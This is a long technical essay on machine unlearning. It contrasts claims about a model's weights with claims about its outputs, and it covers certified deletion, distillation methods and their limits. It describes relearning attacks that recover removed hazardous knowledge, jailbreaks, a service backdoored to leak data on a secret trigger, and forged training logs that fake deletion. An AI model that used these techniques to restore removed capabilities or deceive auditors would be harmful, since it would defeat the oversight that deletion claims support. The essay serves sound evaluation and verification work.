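# Claims about a model's weights and claims about its outputs in AI alignment

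## Claims about weights, claims about outputs, and who can test them

A large language model takes in text and produces text that depends on a very long list of numbers, its weights. Developers, regulators and outside researchers often want to say that a model is safe in some respect, for example that it will not help anyone build a weapon or that it no longer holds a certain person's data. They can state this as a claim about the weights ("the model has forgotten it") or as a claim about the outputs ("the model won't tell you"). The two kinds of claim sound alike, and people often offer evidence for one as if it settled the other. Sometimes it does, depending on the exact claim and on what an adversary can do with the model.

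### Weights, functions and fine-tuning

Language models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units that combine the numbers they receive and pass on the result. A weight is the strength of one connection between two units, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers also call the weights parameters, and write the whole list as θ. Together, θ and the layout of the network determine the probabilities the model gives for the next word or piece of a word after each input text. This mapping from inputs to probabilities is the function the model computes. To produce an answer, the program draws from the probabilities, adds the result to the text and repeats. Two people running the same weights have the same function, though they may see different answers because the draw is random.

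Developers set a model's weights by training it, not by writing them by hand. Training starts from random values, runs examples through the network, and after each batch adjusts the weights in a direction that would have reduced the error. For a leading model, the first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further in the same way, usually on far less data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, but other people can use it to undo the refusals.

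Engineers have to run a model to find out what it does, because they cannot read its behaviour off its weights the way they can, with patience, read a program's behaviour off its source code. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) presents this difference as one of its main contrasts between language models and open-source software.

The outputs do not determine the weights either. In the simplest case, described in the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), swapping two hidden units together with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, randomly shuffled 8,960 units, with their connections, in one block of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The block's outputs changed by less than one hundred-thousandth, which is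 rounding error. Wang also measured the cosine similarity between the block's weights and those of the model's instruction-tuned version, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 that they are unrelated. The shuffle reduced the similarity from about 1.000 to 0.002.

### Five kinds of claim

The most demanding claim about weights is indistinguishability from retraining. A developer who is asked to remove the influence of certain training examples, called the forget set, alters the model and claims that the result is statistically the same as a model trained from scratch on everything else. This means that no test could reliably tell which method produced it. Training involves randomness, so even two runs on the same data usually produce different weights. The comparison therefore has to be between the range of models the alteration might produce and the range that retraining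 might produce.

Training is random in the same way, so Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define the claim over probability distributions. Removal is exact if the two distributions over weights coincide, and approximate if a chosen measure of the gap between them stays below a stated tolerance. They also accept measures of the gap between outputs, so a retrained model can serve as the standard of comparison for either weights or outputs.

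A claim about distance in weight space is much simpler. It reports the size of the difference between the new weights and the old ones, relative to the original. This doesn't show how much the model's behavior changed, just as the number of words changed in a contract doesn't show how much its obligations changed. Adding the word "not" can reverse an obligation, while reordering the clauses can change every page without affecting any obligations, which is roughly what Wang's shuffle did to the network. Wang also measured eight pairs of ordinary models, each a raw model and its instruction-tuned version. Fine-tuning had altered nearly every tensor (the arrays in which software stores weights), including 337 of 339 in Qwen2.5-7B and all 291 in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet it turned text predictors into chat assistants with an average relative change of only 0.6% to about 16%, and cosine similarities of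 0.99 or more.

Distance carries some information. Long additional training on code or mathematics lowered the similarity to between 0.53 and 0.75, and across the eight pairs, larger changes correlated with larger gains on a general-knowledge test. Wang warns against concluding much from eight data points, and the correlation doesn't bound the effect of a small change.

The third weight claim is locality, which means that the developer changed only certain weights, for instance those of a single layer. Anyone who holds both versions of the model can check this by comparing the files. The claim may well be exactly true, but it doesn't establish how the model's outputs changed, just as a garage invoice stating that the mechanic touched only the brakes doesn't establish how the car now drives.

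One measure of a model's outputs is its refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declines. The rate depends on how the requests are worded, which answers happen to be sampled, and who judges whether an answer is a refusal. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, sampled 20 answers to every prompt and had another model judge whether each was a refusal. Two of the authors also labelled 1,200 answers by hand and disagreed about some of them, with a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

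Their main result complicates the retraining standard too. They gave the same safety training to small models pre-trained on the same data with different random seeds, then correlated how often each model failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt (a harmful request disguised to get past the refusals). Two safety-trained copies of one pre-training run correlated at 0.984. Separate runs on the same data correlated at only 0.811, and changing the data as well lowered this only to 0.779. "The model retrained without the forget set" is therefore a family of models that fail on noticeably different prompts.

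The last kind is the evaluation score, the share of questions a model gets right on a fixed test. In safety work, developers often want a low score. A model "at chance" on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge does no better than guessing. But it may score at chance because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge and answers at random anyway. Yoon and colleagues add that a low score isn't the right target if the claim is that a model has forgotten something. A model retrained without the data may still get some answers partly right from what it learned elsewhere, while a model that refuses every question can score near zero and resemble the retrained model less than a higher-scoring one does.

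### Same answers today, different answers after training

Even if two sets of weights give the same outputs, which one a developer has released can matter. A small invented model shows why.

Suppose the model answers a hundred questions about picking locks. It has a hundred storage weights, one per answer, and a single gate weight that multiplies the output of storage. If either the gate weight or the storage weight for an answer is zero, the output is blank, and in both cases the user sees "I don't know".

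Model A learned all hundred answers from a locksmith's manual, and its developer then set its gate to zero. Model B was never trained on the manual, so its storage is empty, but its gate is open. Both models reply "I don't know" to all hundred questions, so someone who can only ask questions cannot tell them apart.

Suppose both models then receive the same further training, on the correct answers to three of the questions. Training changes each weight according to how much a small change to it would reduce the error. In A, changing a storage weight does nothing while the gate is shut, but opening the gate a little improves all three answers. Training therefore opens the gate, and A also gives the other ninety-seven answers, which the further training did not include. In B, changing the gate does nothing because the storage weights are all zero. Training fills the three storage weights it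 has answers for and leaves the other ninety-seven at zero. The effect of a training step depends on the weights, which can be very different in two models with the same function.

A relearning attack fine-tunes an altered model to bring back what its developer meant to remove. The problem affects real models. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little fine-tuning, or even routine compression of the weights to lower precision, brought back material that had supposedly been removed.

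No real network has a labelled gate, and suppressing an output doesn't always leave the information behind it intact. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines a less artificial case, a small network trained to report which features are present in its input and then trained to stop reporting one of them. In some conditions, the suppressed signal remains usable inside the network. In others, changing the bias (a constant added to the output) cannot recover it, and training on the other features can weaken it further. People have to test whether a given model is more like A or more like B, and the test requires more than asking it questions.

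### Three levels of access

What a person can test or attack depends on their access to the model. The usual terms for this access come from work on outside safety testers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending queries and reading outputs), grey-box access (limited access to the internals) and white-box access (full access to the internals). Three levels of access matter for the question of weights and outputs.

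| Access | What a person can observe | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Choose the inputs: rephrase, translate or disguise a request |
| Queries plus fine-tuning through the provider's service | Outputs before and after further training | Submit training examples; the provider runs the training and keeps the weights |
| Full weights | Every weight and every intermediate value in the computation | Run the model privately, fine-tune it towards any objective, edit single weights, pass on copies |

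The colour terms do not correspond exactly to these rungs. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access, and fine-tuning with one's own loss function (the formula that scores errors during training) as white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines grey-box access as being able to see things like written reasoning and raw output scores, and does not mention fine-tuning in its definition. When a developer reports "grey-box testing", readers therefore can't tell whether anyone was allowed to retrain the model, and only retraining would have distinguished A from B.

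Someone who can only query a model can check its refusal rate or score on the inputs they try. Charnock and colleagues point out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off). Someone who can also fine-tune the model through a service can attempt a relearning attack, but the provider runs the training and could screen the examples. This is presumably why Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning for evaluators.

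Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and examine them without going through the developer. Bengio and colleagues stress that a developer cannot recall weights after release, and that someone who stole a closed model's weights would be in much the same position as someone who downloaded an open model's. A developer can give an evaluator white-box access while keeping the weights on its own servers, by offering many of the same tools through an interface.

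A person with the full weights can check claims about distance and locality if they also have the original weights, but they can't check a claim that the model is indistinguishable from a retrained one. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) considered a dishonest developer who leaves the model unchanged but wants to claim that a record has been removed. Each training step uses the average adjustment over a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. The developer can therefore replace every batch in the training log that contains the record with a near-equivalent one that doesn't, and present a plausible history in which the same weights were produced without the record. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an outsider can audit only the procedure, not the resulting weights.

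They go further and argue that defining removal by comparing weights is a mistake. That seems right for definitions that compare one set of weights with another. A definition over distributions already describes a procedure, so it arguably avoids the objection, but inspecting a single model cannot confirm that the definition is met.

The strongest claim about a model's weights is the hardest to check, even for someone who has the weights, and publishing more does not help much. Zingg and colleagues note that even when a developer releases weights, data and training code together, outsiders have no practical way to confirm that the weights came from that data and code, because retraining is expensive and a second run on the same data will almost certainly produce different weights. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likewise treats comparison with a retrained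 model as generally not auditable, and proposes a criterion on outputs instead.

### Four questions for every case

Yoon and colleagues advise readers of unlearning papers to look for the guarantee claimed and the baseline behind it. With the adversary and the test added, this becomes four questions to put to any safety claim of this sort:

1. What exactly is the claim, and is it about weights or about outputs?
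2. Which adversary does it cover: one who can only send queries, one who can also fine-tune, or one who holds the weights?
3. What did anyone actually test or prove?
4. What follows at the other level?

The developer of model A reports that the model declines all hundred lockpicking questions, which is a claim about outputs. The claim covers people who can only ask the model questions, and the evidence for it is a hundred questions phrased in one way. The result doesn't show whether A's weights contain lockpicking knowledge, since model B also declines all hundred and its weights contain none.

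*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite case. A developer removes every in-copyright image of Spiderman from the training data and trains a new image model from scratch. This meets the retraining standard exactly, and the guarantee holds even against someone who has the weights, because the images never influenced them. But it gives no assurance about outputs, because generative models combine what they have learned from other material and may still produce a figure that looks like Spiderman.

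## Certified deletion: a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the data

Retraining without the forget set completely removes its influence, but takes about as much compute as the original training run. In certified deletion, the developer instead alters the existing model, which takes less compute, and provides a proof that the altered weights could almost as easily have come from retraining. This is a claim about weights, but it also limits what the model can do, even after someone downloads and fine-tunes it.

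### The definition

In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) set out the problem of deleting single records from a trained model without retraining it. They solved it for k-means, a method that sorts data points into k groups. Their two algorithms made deletion more than 100 times as efficient on average across six datasets, with groups of similar quality. They also proposed a weaker goal, in which the altered model only has to be close to a retrained one, using a definition of closeness borrowed from differential privacy.

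Differential privacy is a property of a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and returns a result, such as a statistic or a trained model. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's record and any set of possible results, the probability that the result is in that set with one dataset is at most e^ε times the probability with the other, plus δ. When ε and δ are small, someone who sees the result learns little about whether the person's record was in the data.

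Certified deletion applies the same inequality to a different pair. Let U be the weights that the deletion procedure returns, and R the weights that retraining on the retain set returns. Both are random. The procedure is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from retraining if, for every set S of possible weight settings,

Pr[U in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R in S] + δ, and

Pr[R in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U in S] + δ.

If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical. At ε = 0.1 the probabilities may differ by a factor of up to about 1.1, at ε = 1 by up to about 2.7, and at ε = 5 by up to about 148. δ, commonly set to 0.00001, allows a small extra gap, which matters mainly for events that almost never happen under retraining.

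A model trained with differential privacy needs no deletion step, because it is already close to a model trained without any given record. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (Regehr, Kamath and Lowy, 2026) calls this approach overly conservative, because training has to hide every possible deletion before anyone knows which records will be deleted. The guarantee also weakens as the forget set grows, so an ε of 0.1 for one record becomes 10 for a hundred. A deletion procedure runs after the records to be removed are known, so it can use less noise.

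### Removing an example from a linear model

*The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) counts "certified removal" (Guo and co-authors, 2020) among the first deletion methods with a guarantee of this kind. Certified removal works for linear classifiers, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features. With a suitable loss function and a penalty on large weights, the loss of such a model is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, so a developer can estimate how removing an example moves that point.

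1. The developer trains on all the data, but adds a random tilt to the loss: a term b·w, where w is the list of weights and b is a random vector drawn once and kept secret.
2. When a deletion request arrives, the developer takes the example out of the loss and computes the slope at the current weights. With the example included, the slope was zero. Now it isn't.
3. The developer takes one Newton step, which uses the slope and the curvature of the bowl to jump to where the new lowest point should be. If the loss were exactly quadratic, the jump would land on it.
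4. Most losses aren't quadratic, so a small slope r remains. The developer computes an upper limit on its size and keeps a running total over successive deletions. Once the total exceeds what the random tilt can hide, the developer has to retrain.

The leftover slope r depends on the deleted example and could reveal it, but the random tilt b hides it. At the lowest point of the tilted loss, the slope of the ordinary loss is exactly −b. After the Newton step it is −b + r, so the new weights are exactly the ones that retraining would have produced if it had drawn the tilt b − r instead of b. If the tilts vary by much more than the size of r, b and b − r are almost equally likely to be drawn, and the weights reveal almost nothing about which procedure produced them. Noisier tilts give a smaller ε but also move the model further from the best fit.

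All of this depends on a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. A neural network's loss has many low points, and retraining without an example may end at a quite different one.

### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, don't try to predict where retraining would end up. Their procedure makes the starting point matter less and less. It first treats the weights as one long vector and, if the vector is longer than a limit C₀, scales it down to that length. Then it runs T steps of fine-tuning on the retained data only. In each step it caps the length of the computed adjustment at C₁, multiplies it by a learning rate γ, and adds independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every weight. The result is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the reference if

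σ² = 9 × ln(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

This follows from comparing two runs of the procedure, one starting from the original model and the other from a model retrained without the forget set. After the scaling, the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. The steps use only retained data, and the cap ensures that each step pushes the runs apart by at most 2C₁γ. After T steps, the gap is therefore at most 2(C₀ + C₁γT), and T rounds of noise have blurred it. Extra steps add noise but also allow more drift, and the noise needed per step is lowest at T = C₀/(γC₁).

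The argument holds whatever the shape of the loss. Earlier methods for neural networks required a smooth loss, and most required the developer to know how smooth it was, which is rarely feasible for a modern network. After the noisy stage, the developer can keep fine-tuning on the retained data without noise. This repairs the model's accuracy and can't bring back the forget set's influence, because it doesn't use that data.

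Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, deleting a random tenth of the training images with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. For a network with about 4,000 weights trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), the method was more accurate than retraining at every training budget they tried. On two harder datasets, they also counted how many passes over the data each method needed to reach a given accuracy.

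| Images and model | Accuracy | Passes with certified deletion | Passes with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, network with 20,000 weights | 40% | 10 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, network with 20,000 weights | 50% | 23 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, new final layers on a pre-trained network | 85% | 9 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-100, new final layers on a pre-trained network | 60% | 32 | 34 |

In the last two rows, the team deleted the images only from the new final layers. The rest of the network was trained on public data and stayed frozen, so the certificate covers the whole model. Differentially private training did far worse, never exceeding 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 50 passes, even with ε = 50.

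However, the noise levels in the paper's appendix look too small for the stated guarantee. In one MNIST setting simple enough to check by hand, C₀ = 0.01 and a single step moves the weights by at most another 0.01, so the two runs can end up 0.04 apart. Hiding a gap of 0.04 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 takes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.15, but the paper lists 0.028. With a standard deviation of 0.028, the same worst-case calculation gives an ε of about 6.6. The CIFAR-10 settings for this method that can be checked in the same way show the same pattern. Unless the experiments used more noise than the paper lists, the accuracies in the table belong to a much weaker certificate, though this doesn't affect the theorem.

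Scale is the other difficulty, as Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge. The procedure adds noise to every weight, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. A language model with seven billion weights has 350,000 times as many as their CIFAR-10 network. Even in the MNIST setting, the smaller noise has a length of about 1.8, while the scaled-down original has a length of at most 0.01, so it seems unlikely that much of the original survives. Koloskova and colleagues take the quick recovery of accuracy during later fine-tuning as a sign that useful information remained, but the noise may also have provided a good starting point for training.

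### What the certificate implies about outputs

For any test that takes a model's weights and returns "pass" or "fail", the altered model's probability of passing is at most e^ε times the retrained model's, plus δ. This is because the weight settings that pass form a set, and the definition's inequality holds for every set of weight settings. If the test involves chance, the inequality holds for each fixed outcome of the random draws, so it also holds on average over them.

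(Koloskova and colleagues write their definition for single weight settings, which would make it empty, since with continuous noise every exact setting has probability zero. Their proofs cover all sets.)

The test can be anything that someone could compute from the weights, such as the answer to one question, the results of a whole exam, or the results of that exam after downloading the model and fine-tuning it for a month on chemistry papers. Because the attack is part of the test, the bound covers relearning attacks without anyone having to anticipate them. The attacker may have unlimited computing power and even a copy of the deleted examples, as long as the comparison is with a retrained model under the same attack. If the attacker tries a hundred attacks, the bound also applies to the event that at least one of them works.

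Suppose a model retrained without some hazardous data has a 2% chance of passing a hazard test after an attack. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the certified model's chance of passing is at most 2.718 × 0.02 + 0.00001, or 5.44%. At ε = 0.1 the limit is about 2.2%. At ε = 5 the formula gives 297%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%. Applying the inequality to the probability of failing instead lowers the limit on passing to 99.3%, which is still too high to be useful.

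| Retrained model passes with probability | Limit at ε = 0.1 | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 0.0011% | 0.0013% | 0.016% |
| 2% | 2.2% | 5.4% | 99.3% |
| 60% | 63.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% |

The top row shows a case that these certificates handle well. A model that never saw a person's phone number has almost no chance of reciting it, so even ε = 5 keeps the risk very low. Hazardous knowledge is a worse fit, because a retrained model may learn or infer some of it from other material, and the factor e^ε then multiplies a probability that isn't tiny.

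The lockpicking model with the shut gate could never have received a useful certificate, because a few lessons followed by a test would always distinguish it from the model with empty storage. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found a similar problem with real deletion methods. They applied several common ones to image classifiers and then attacked the resulting models to recover the deleted knowledge. Under attack, the models from every method except fine-tuning on retained data differed markedly from the retrained model. Zhang and colleagues also use the inheritance argument. They derive limits on how much knowledge small changes to the weights can recover, then extend those limits to certified models because these are indistinguishable from retrained ones.

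### Conditions on the guarantee

As in the Spiderman case, the bound offers little reassurance if models retrained without the data are still hazardous, and here the certificate also allows some difference from those models. If retrained models pass the hazard test 60% of the time, the developer's model could pass up to 85% of the time and still meet a certificate with ε = 1.

The probabilities also apply to the procedure before it runs. A developer who runs the deletion twenty times and releases the version that scores best on some test is using a different procedure, whose chance of passing that test can be up to twenty times that of a single run.

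Certified deletion doesn't protect against anyone who kept the old weights. The definition limits what someone can learn from the new weights alone, but a person with both versions can compare them to see what changed, or use the old one. If a developer released the original model openly, certified deletion protects the person whose data was deleted only against people who didn't download that version.

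*Forget Unlearning* (2022) finds existing deletion methods inadequate when deletion requests depend on previously released models, and even when they don't. Suppose a published model reveals something about Ann, and this prompts several of her relatives to have their records deleted. Ann then has her own record deleted. The pattern of missing records still holds information about her, and a model retrained on the remaining data may reveal it. The paper proposes protecting the privacy of the remaining records as well. Koloskova and colleagues' definition covers a series of requests only if the requests don't depend on the models released along the way.

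Some definitions don't use plain retraining as the reference. Koloskova and colleagues require only that some procedure without access to the forget set would produce nearly the same distribution. In their proofs, this procedure retrains the model and then scales, noises and fine-tunes it exactly as the deletion procedure does. This is enough to show that the forget set has little influence, but the extra steps may make a retrained model behave quite differently. A developer who wants to use the 5.44% calculation would have to measure the 2% on the retrained model after those steps.

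Regehr and colleagues show that when ε is very large, a definition of this type can certify a deletion that leaves the model almost unchanged. They study strongly convex (bowl-shaped) losses and compare the deletion procedure with the same procedure run on the retained data with an empty request. Given the empty request, their algorithm usually returns a point near the retrained model, but with a tiny probability it returns a point from a much wider region that contains every full-data model a permitted deletion could have started from. Given a real deletion request, it usually returns a point close to the full-data model. This result is enormously more likely than it was under the empty request, but the definition allows the probability to grow by a factor of e^ε, which is larger still if ε is much larger than the number of weights. The certificate therefore holds even though the developer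 has released nearly the original model. Regehr and colleagues also prove that until ε is roughly as large as the number of weights, no procedure can do substantially better than retraining from scratch, so this can't happen at ε = 1. But a reader can learn very little from the word "certified" without the value of ε.

### Two challenges to the output bound

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that even certified indistinguishability from a retrained model "does not translate into any guarantee on output behaviour". They reason that a small change to a network's weights can change its outputs a lot, so a model with weights close to the retrained model's may still behave differently.

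The certificate measures whether deletion and retraining can be told apart by the weights they produce, not how close those weights are. Suppose a deletion procedure always sets a certain weight to 1.000, and retraining always sets it to 1.001. The two values are very close, but anyone can tell which procedure was used by reading the last digit. Now suppose that deletion and retraining both pick at random from the same million very different models. Any two picks will probably be far apart, but the procedures are indistinguishable. Alkhatib and colleagues state the definition correctly, over all sets of weights, and the limit on outputs follows directly from it.

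They also computed heat maps of the parts of a forgotten image that mattered most to a classifier, once for a model treated with Koloskova and colleagues' method and once for a retrained model. The two maps look clearly different, but this compares only one model from each procedure. Two retrained models would probably differ as well, given how much separately trained models varied in Chang and colleagues' jailbreak tests. To test the certificate, someone would have to run both procedures many times and compare how often each outcome occurs.

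Their objection does hold for absolute claims. The certificate limits the altered model's pass rate only relative to the reference's, and measuring the reference's pass rate requires retraining, probably several times, which deletion was meant to avoid. Alkhatib and colleagues would prefer to certify outputs directly. They complain that researchers keep falling back on retrained models to check their methods, and even with a certificate, researchers would still need retrained models to know how the altered model will behave.

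The second challenge comes from Hsu and colleagues, who added faint noise to images that a classifier had supposedly forgotten and compared how often the altered model and a retrained model still labelled them correctly. If the altered model does better, they call the difference residual knowledge. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of about 0.03, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed it. They conclude that the certified guarantees don't naturally extend to deliberately perturbed inputs.

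The inheritance argument covers perturbing an image and showing it to the model, since a person can compute the result from the weights. Hsu and colleagues themselves note that indistinguishability survives any such processing. Their finding doesn't contradict this, because the certificate compares probabilities over many runs, while their ratio compares one particular altered model with one particular retrained model. Two models retrained from different random seeds would also disagree on some noisy images, and each would seem to have residual knowledge of the images it happened to handle better. This ordinary variation doesn't show up in the paper's main comparison because the retrained model scores exactly 1 by definition.

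Hsu and colleagues also state a theorem that perturbed inputs make the two models easier to tell apart with probability 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)). At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this is about 0.003%, or one run in 30,000. This can only be an upper limit, because two identical distributions also satisfy the definition at these values, and the effect never occurs between them. A second theorem, that some disagreement is inevitable, has a similarly tiny factor in front and assumes that the models already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs.

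The experiments are more informative about methods whose guarantees are weak or missing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the retained images left about as much residual knowledge as the original model had. A method based on a linear approximation of the network came within about three percentage points of retraining on the usual accuracy measures, but the resulting model still recognised noisy versions of the deleted images too often. Accuracy on the deleted images themselves is evidently a weak test of deletion. Hsu and colleagues propose training the model to fail on the noisy versions, and with larger perturbations it recognises them less often than a retrained model does. They regard this as tolerable, but under the two-sided definition this difference also distinguishes the two models.

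### Forged histories

The certificate is about a procedure, so an outsider needs evidence that the developer ran that procedure. The weights can't supply this evidence because, as Thudi and colleagues showed, a developer can forge a training log using near-equivalent batches. Their theorem, which Alkhatib and colleagues restate, assumes a forger who can choose training batches freely and draw unlimited new examples. For almost every dataset, this forger can match the training history using a second dataset that shares no examples with the first.

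Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that indistinguishability is practically empty as an objective. This seems too strong, because a developer who runs the noisy fine-tuning gives real protection to the person whose data was deleted, even if a dishonest developer could fake it. But that person has to take the developer's word that the fine-tuning was run.

Forging is also harder in practice than the theorem may suggest. The theorem shows that suitable examples exist, but not that they are easy to find, and a real developer has only a finite dataset to search. Near-equivalent batches leave a small error at each step. A checker who replays the log can reject any step whose error is larger than the rounding differences between chips, so the forger has to match batches far more precisely. But replaying the log requires the training data and about as much computing power as the original run.

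In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) look for a more efficient way to check the procedure. They first prove that queries alone can't verify differentially private training. A dishonest developer can offer a training service that behaves correctly unless the submitted dataset contains a valid digital signature, which makes it reveal the private data. Nobody without the signing key can trigger this, so an auditor won't discover it, however many queries they make.

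Bell and colleagues propose a cryptographic proof instead. The developer commits to the training data in advance, then proves to a verifier that the training met the conditions of the privacy theorem, without revealing the data or the model. They choose a training method for which the verifier only has to confirm that a solution lies near the lowest point of the loss, which takes less computation than finding the solution. For a logistic regression model on data the size of MNIST, verification took three hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for the previous approach. They show that the technique also works for approximate deletion, but it relies on a convex loss, so it can't yet verify deletion from a neural network.

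## Matching a retrained model's outputs without matching its weights

Proving that altered weights could have come from retraining is hard for large networks, so most unlearning methods for language models instead adjust the model until its outputs roughly match those of a retrained model. For someone who can only send queries, this is as good as retraining, provided the match holds on every input. It is usually difficult to establish whether it also protects against someone who can fine-tune the model, because nobody has the retrained model to compare with. Two groups of researchers avoided this problem by working with networks small enough to retrain.

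### Copying a model that never saw the data

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested output matching under the most favorable conditions they could. They trained small language models from scratch on two tasks. In one, a model with about 100 million weights was supposed to keep English and lose Korean, and in the other, a model with about 300 million weights was supposed to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division. For each task they trained a base model on all the material and an "oracle", which is the retrained model of the earlier sections, on only the material to be kept.

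They then trained two students to copy the oracle, one starting from the base model's weights and the other from random weights. They used distillation, which trains a student to reproduce all of the teacher's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). These probabilities carry more information than the correct answer alone. The training texts included the unwanted domain, so both students were trained to match the oracle's poor performance at Korean or multiplication.

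Lee and colleagues measured the match by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given text, this is the sum over all possible next tokens of P × ln(P/Q), where P is the oracle's probability for the token and Q is the student's. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the oracle gives two tokens 50% each, the divergence is 0.51 for a student that gives them 90% and 10%, and 0.0002 for one that gives them 51% and 49%. Both students in the study averaged close to zero.

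The team then ran a relearning attack, fine-tuning the oracle and both students on the unwanted domain for 500 steps (about 8 million tokens for Korean and 2 million for arithmetic). They repeated this over a range of learning rates and used the attacker's best result at each point. The student that had started from the base model recovered the lost skill quickly, while the one that had started from random weights recovered it about as slowly as the oracle.

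The two students had the same teacher, texts and training objective, so the difference must come from their starting weights. This resembles the lockpicking example, except that nobody built a gate into the network. It is also stronger evidence than an ordinary relearning attack on an unlearned model, where a better unlearning method might have resisted the attack, because here the target outputs were the right ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports a milder version of this result, in which language models with nearly identical accuracy on the forgotten material relearned it to different degrees.

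An average divergence near zero doesn't guarantee a match on every input, and even an adversary who can only send queries could exploit the exceptions. A divergence of 10 on one text in a million adds only 0.00001 to the average, and a jailbreak may be such a text. But such differences probably don't explain the fast relearning, since the randomly initialised student also had a near-zero average.

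### Unlearning first, then distilling

A developer who needs to remove a skill from a model has no oracle, but can suppress the skill by ordinary means and then distil the resulting model into a randomly initialised network. Lee and colleagues call this Unlearn-and-Distill, and tried it with three ways of suppressing the skill. One of them, MaxEnt, pushes the model's predictions on unwanted text towards uniform guessing. It raised the average error on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, about what uniform guessing over the vocabulary would give, while the error on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. On arithmetic, it cut accuracy at multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, but also lowered accuracy at addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%.

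The distilled students resisted relearning better than the suppressed models they had copied, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained on filtered data. One exception was on arithmetic, where RMU, a method that disturbs the model's internal representations, suppressed the skill poorly and the student relearned it fast. In another, the team suppressed a small model's ability to write stories involving trees and then distilled the model, and the student was also vulnerable to relearning.

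A teacher model's outputs can evidently pass on the information that the developer wants to remove. Lee and colleagues give the example of a company with data centres in two places, one of which should stay secret. A training sentence mentions only the public location, but a teacher that learned both gives the secret one some probability when it predicts the end of that sentence, and the student learns from that prediction. Unlike certified noisy fine-tuning, distillation relies on a teacher, and the forget set may have influenced every prediction that teacher makes. The student's resistance therefore has to be tested, because the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

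Distillation into a fresh network is expensive. In these experiments the student received as many training steps as the model it replaced. Lee and colleagues therefore propose a version with an adjustable cost, called UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs:

1. The developer suppresses the unwanted skill by any ordinary method and keeps the result as the teacher.
2. The developer makes a damaged copy, replacing each weight by (1 − α) × its old value + α × β × a random number of the kind used to initialise networks. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains a little noise.
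3. The developer trains the damaged copy to reproduce the teacher's outputs until it recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted material.

At α = 0 the copy is the suppressed model, and at α = 1 it is a fresh network. Between these values, more damage gave more resistance but took longer to repair. The team scored resistance on a scale from 0%, for the suppressed model, to 100%, for a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. UNDO reached 100% using 60–80% of the compute needed for that retraining, with labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Reaching 50% took about 30% of the retraining compute. A commenter on the post had hoped for near-perfect resistance with 1% of the compute and called the method "brutally expensive". The team answered that laboratories distil many of their models anyway, which would reduce the extra compute needed.

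It isn't clear how well the recipe scales. When the team tried it on Gemma-2-2B, a public model Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens, they could distil on only 300 million, 0.015% as many. With α = 0.25, the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, fell from 55% to 49%. With α = 0.6, which had worked well on the small models, it fell to 25%, which is chance. At α = 0.25, other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation, and they may be right, but nobody has yet shown the small models' strong result at that size.

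### Forgotten images that return unprompted

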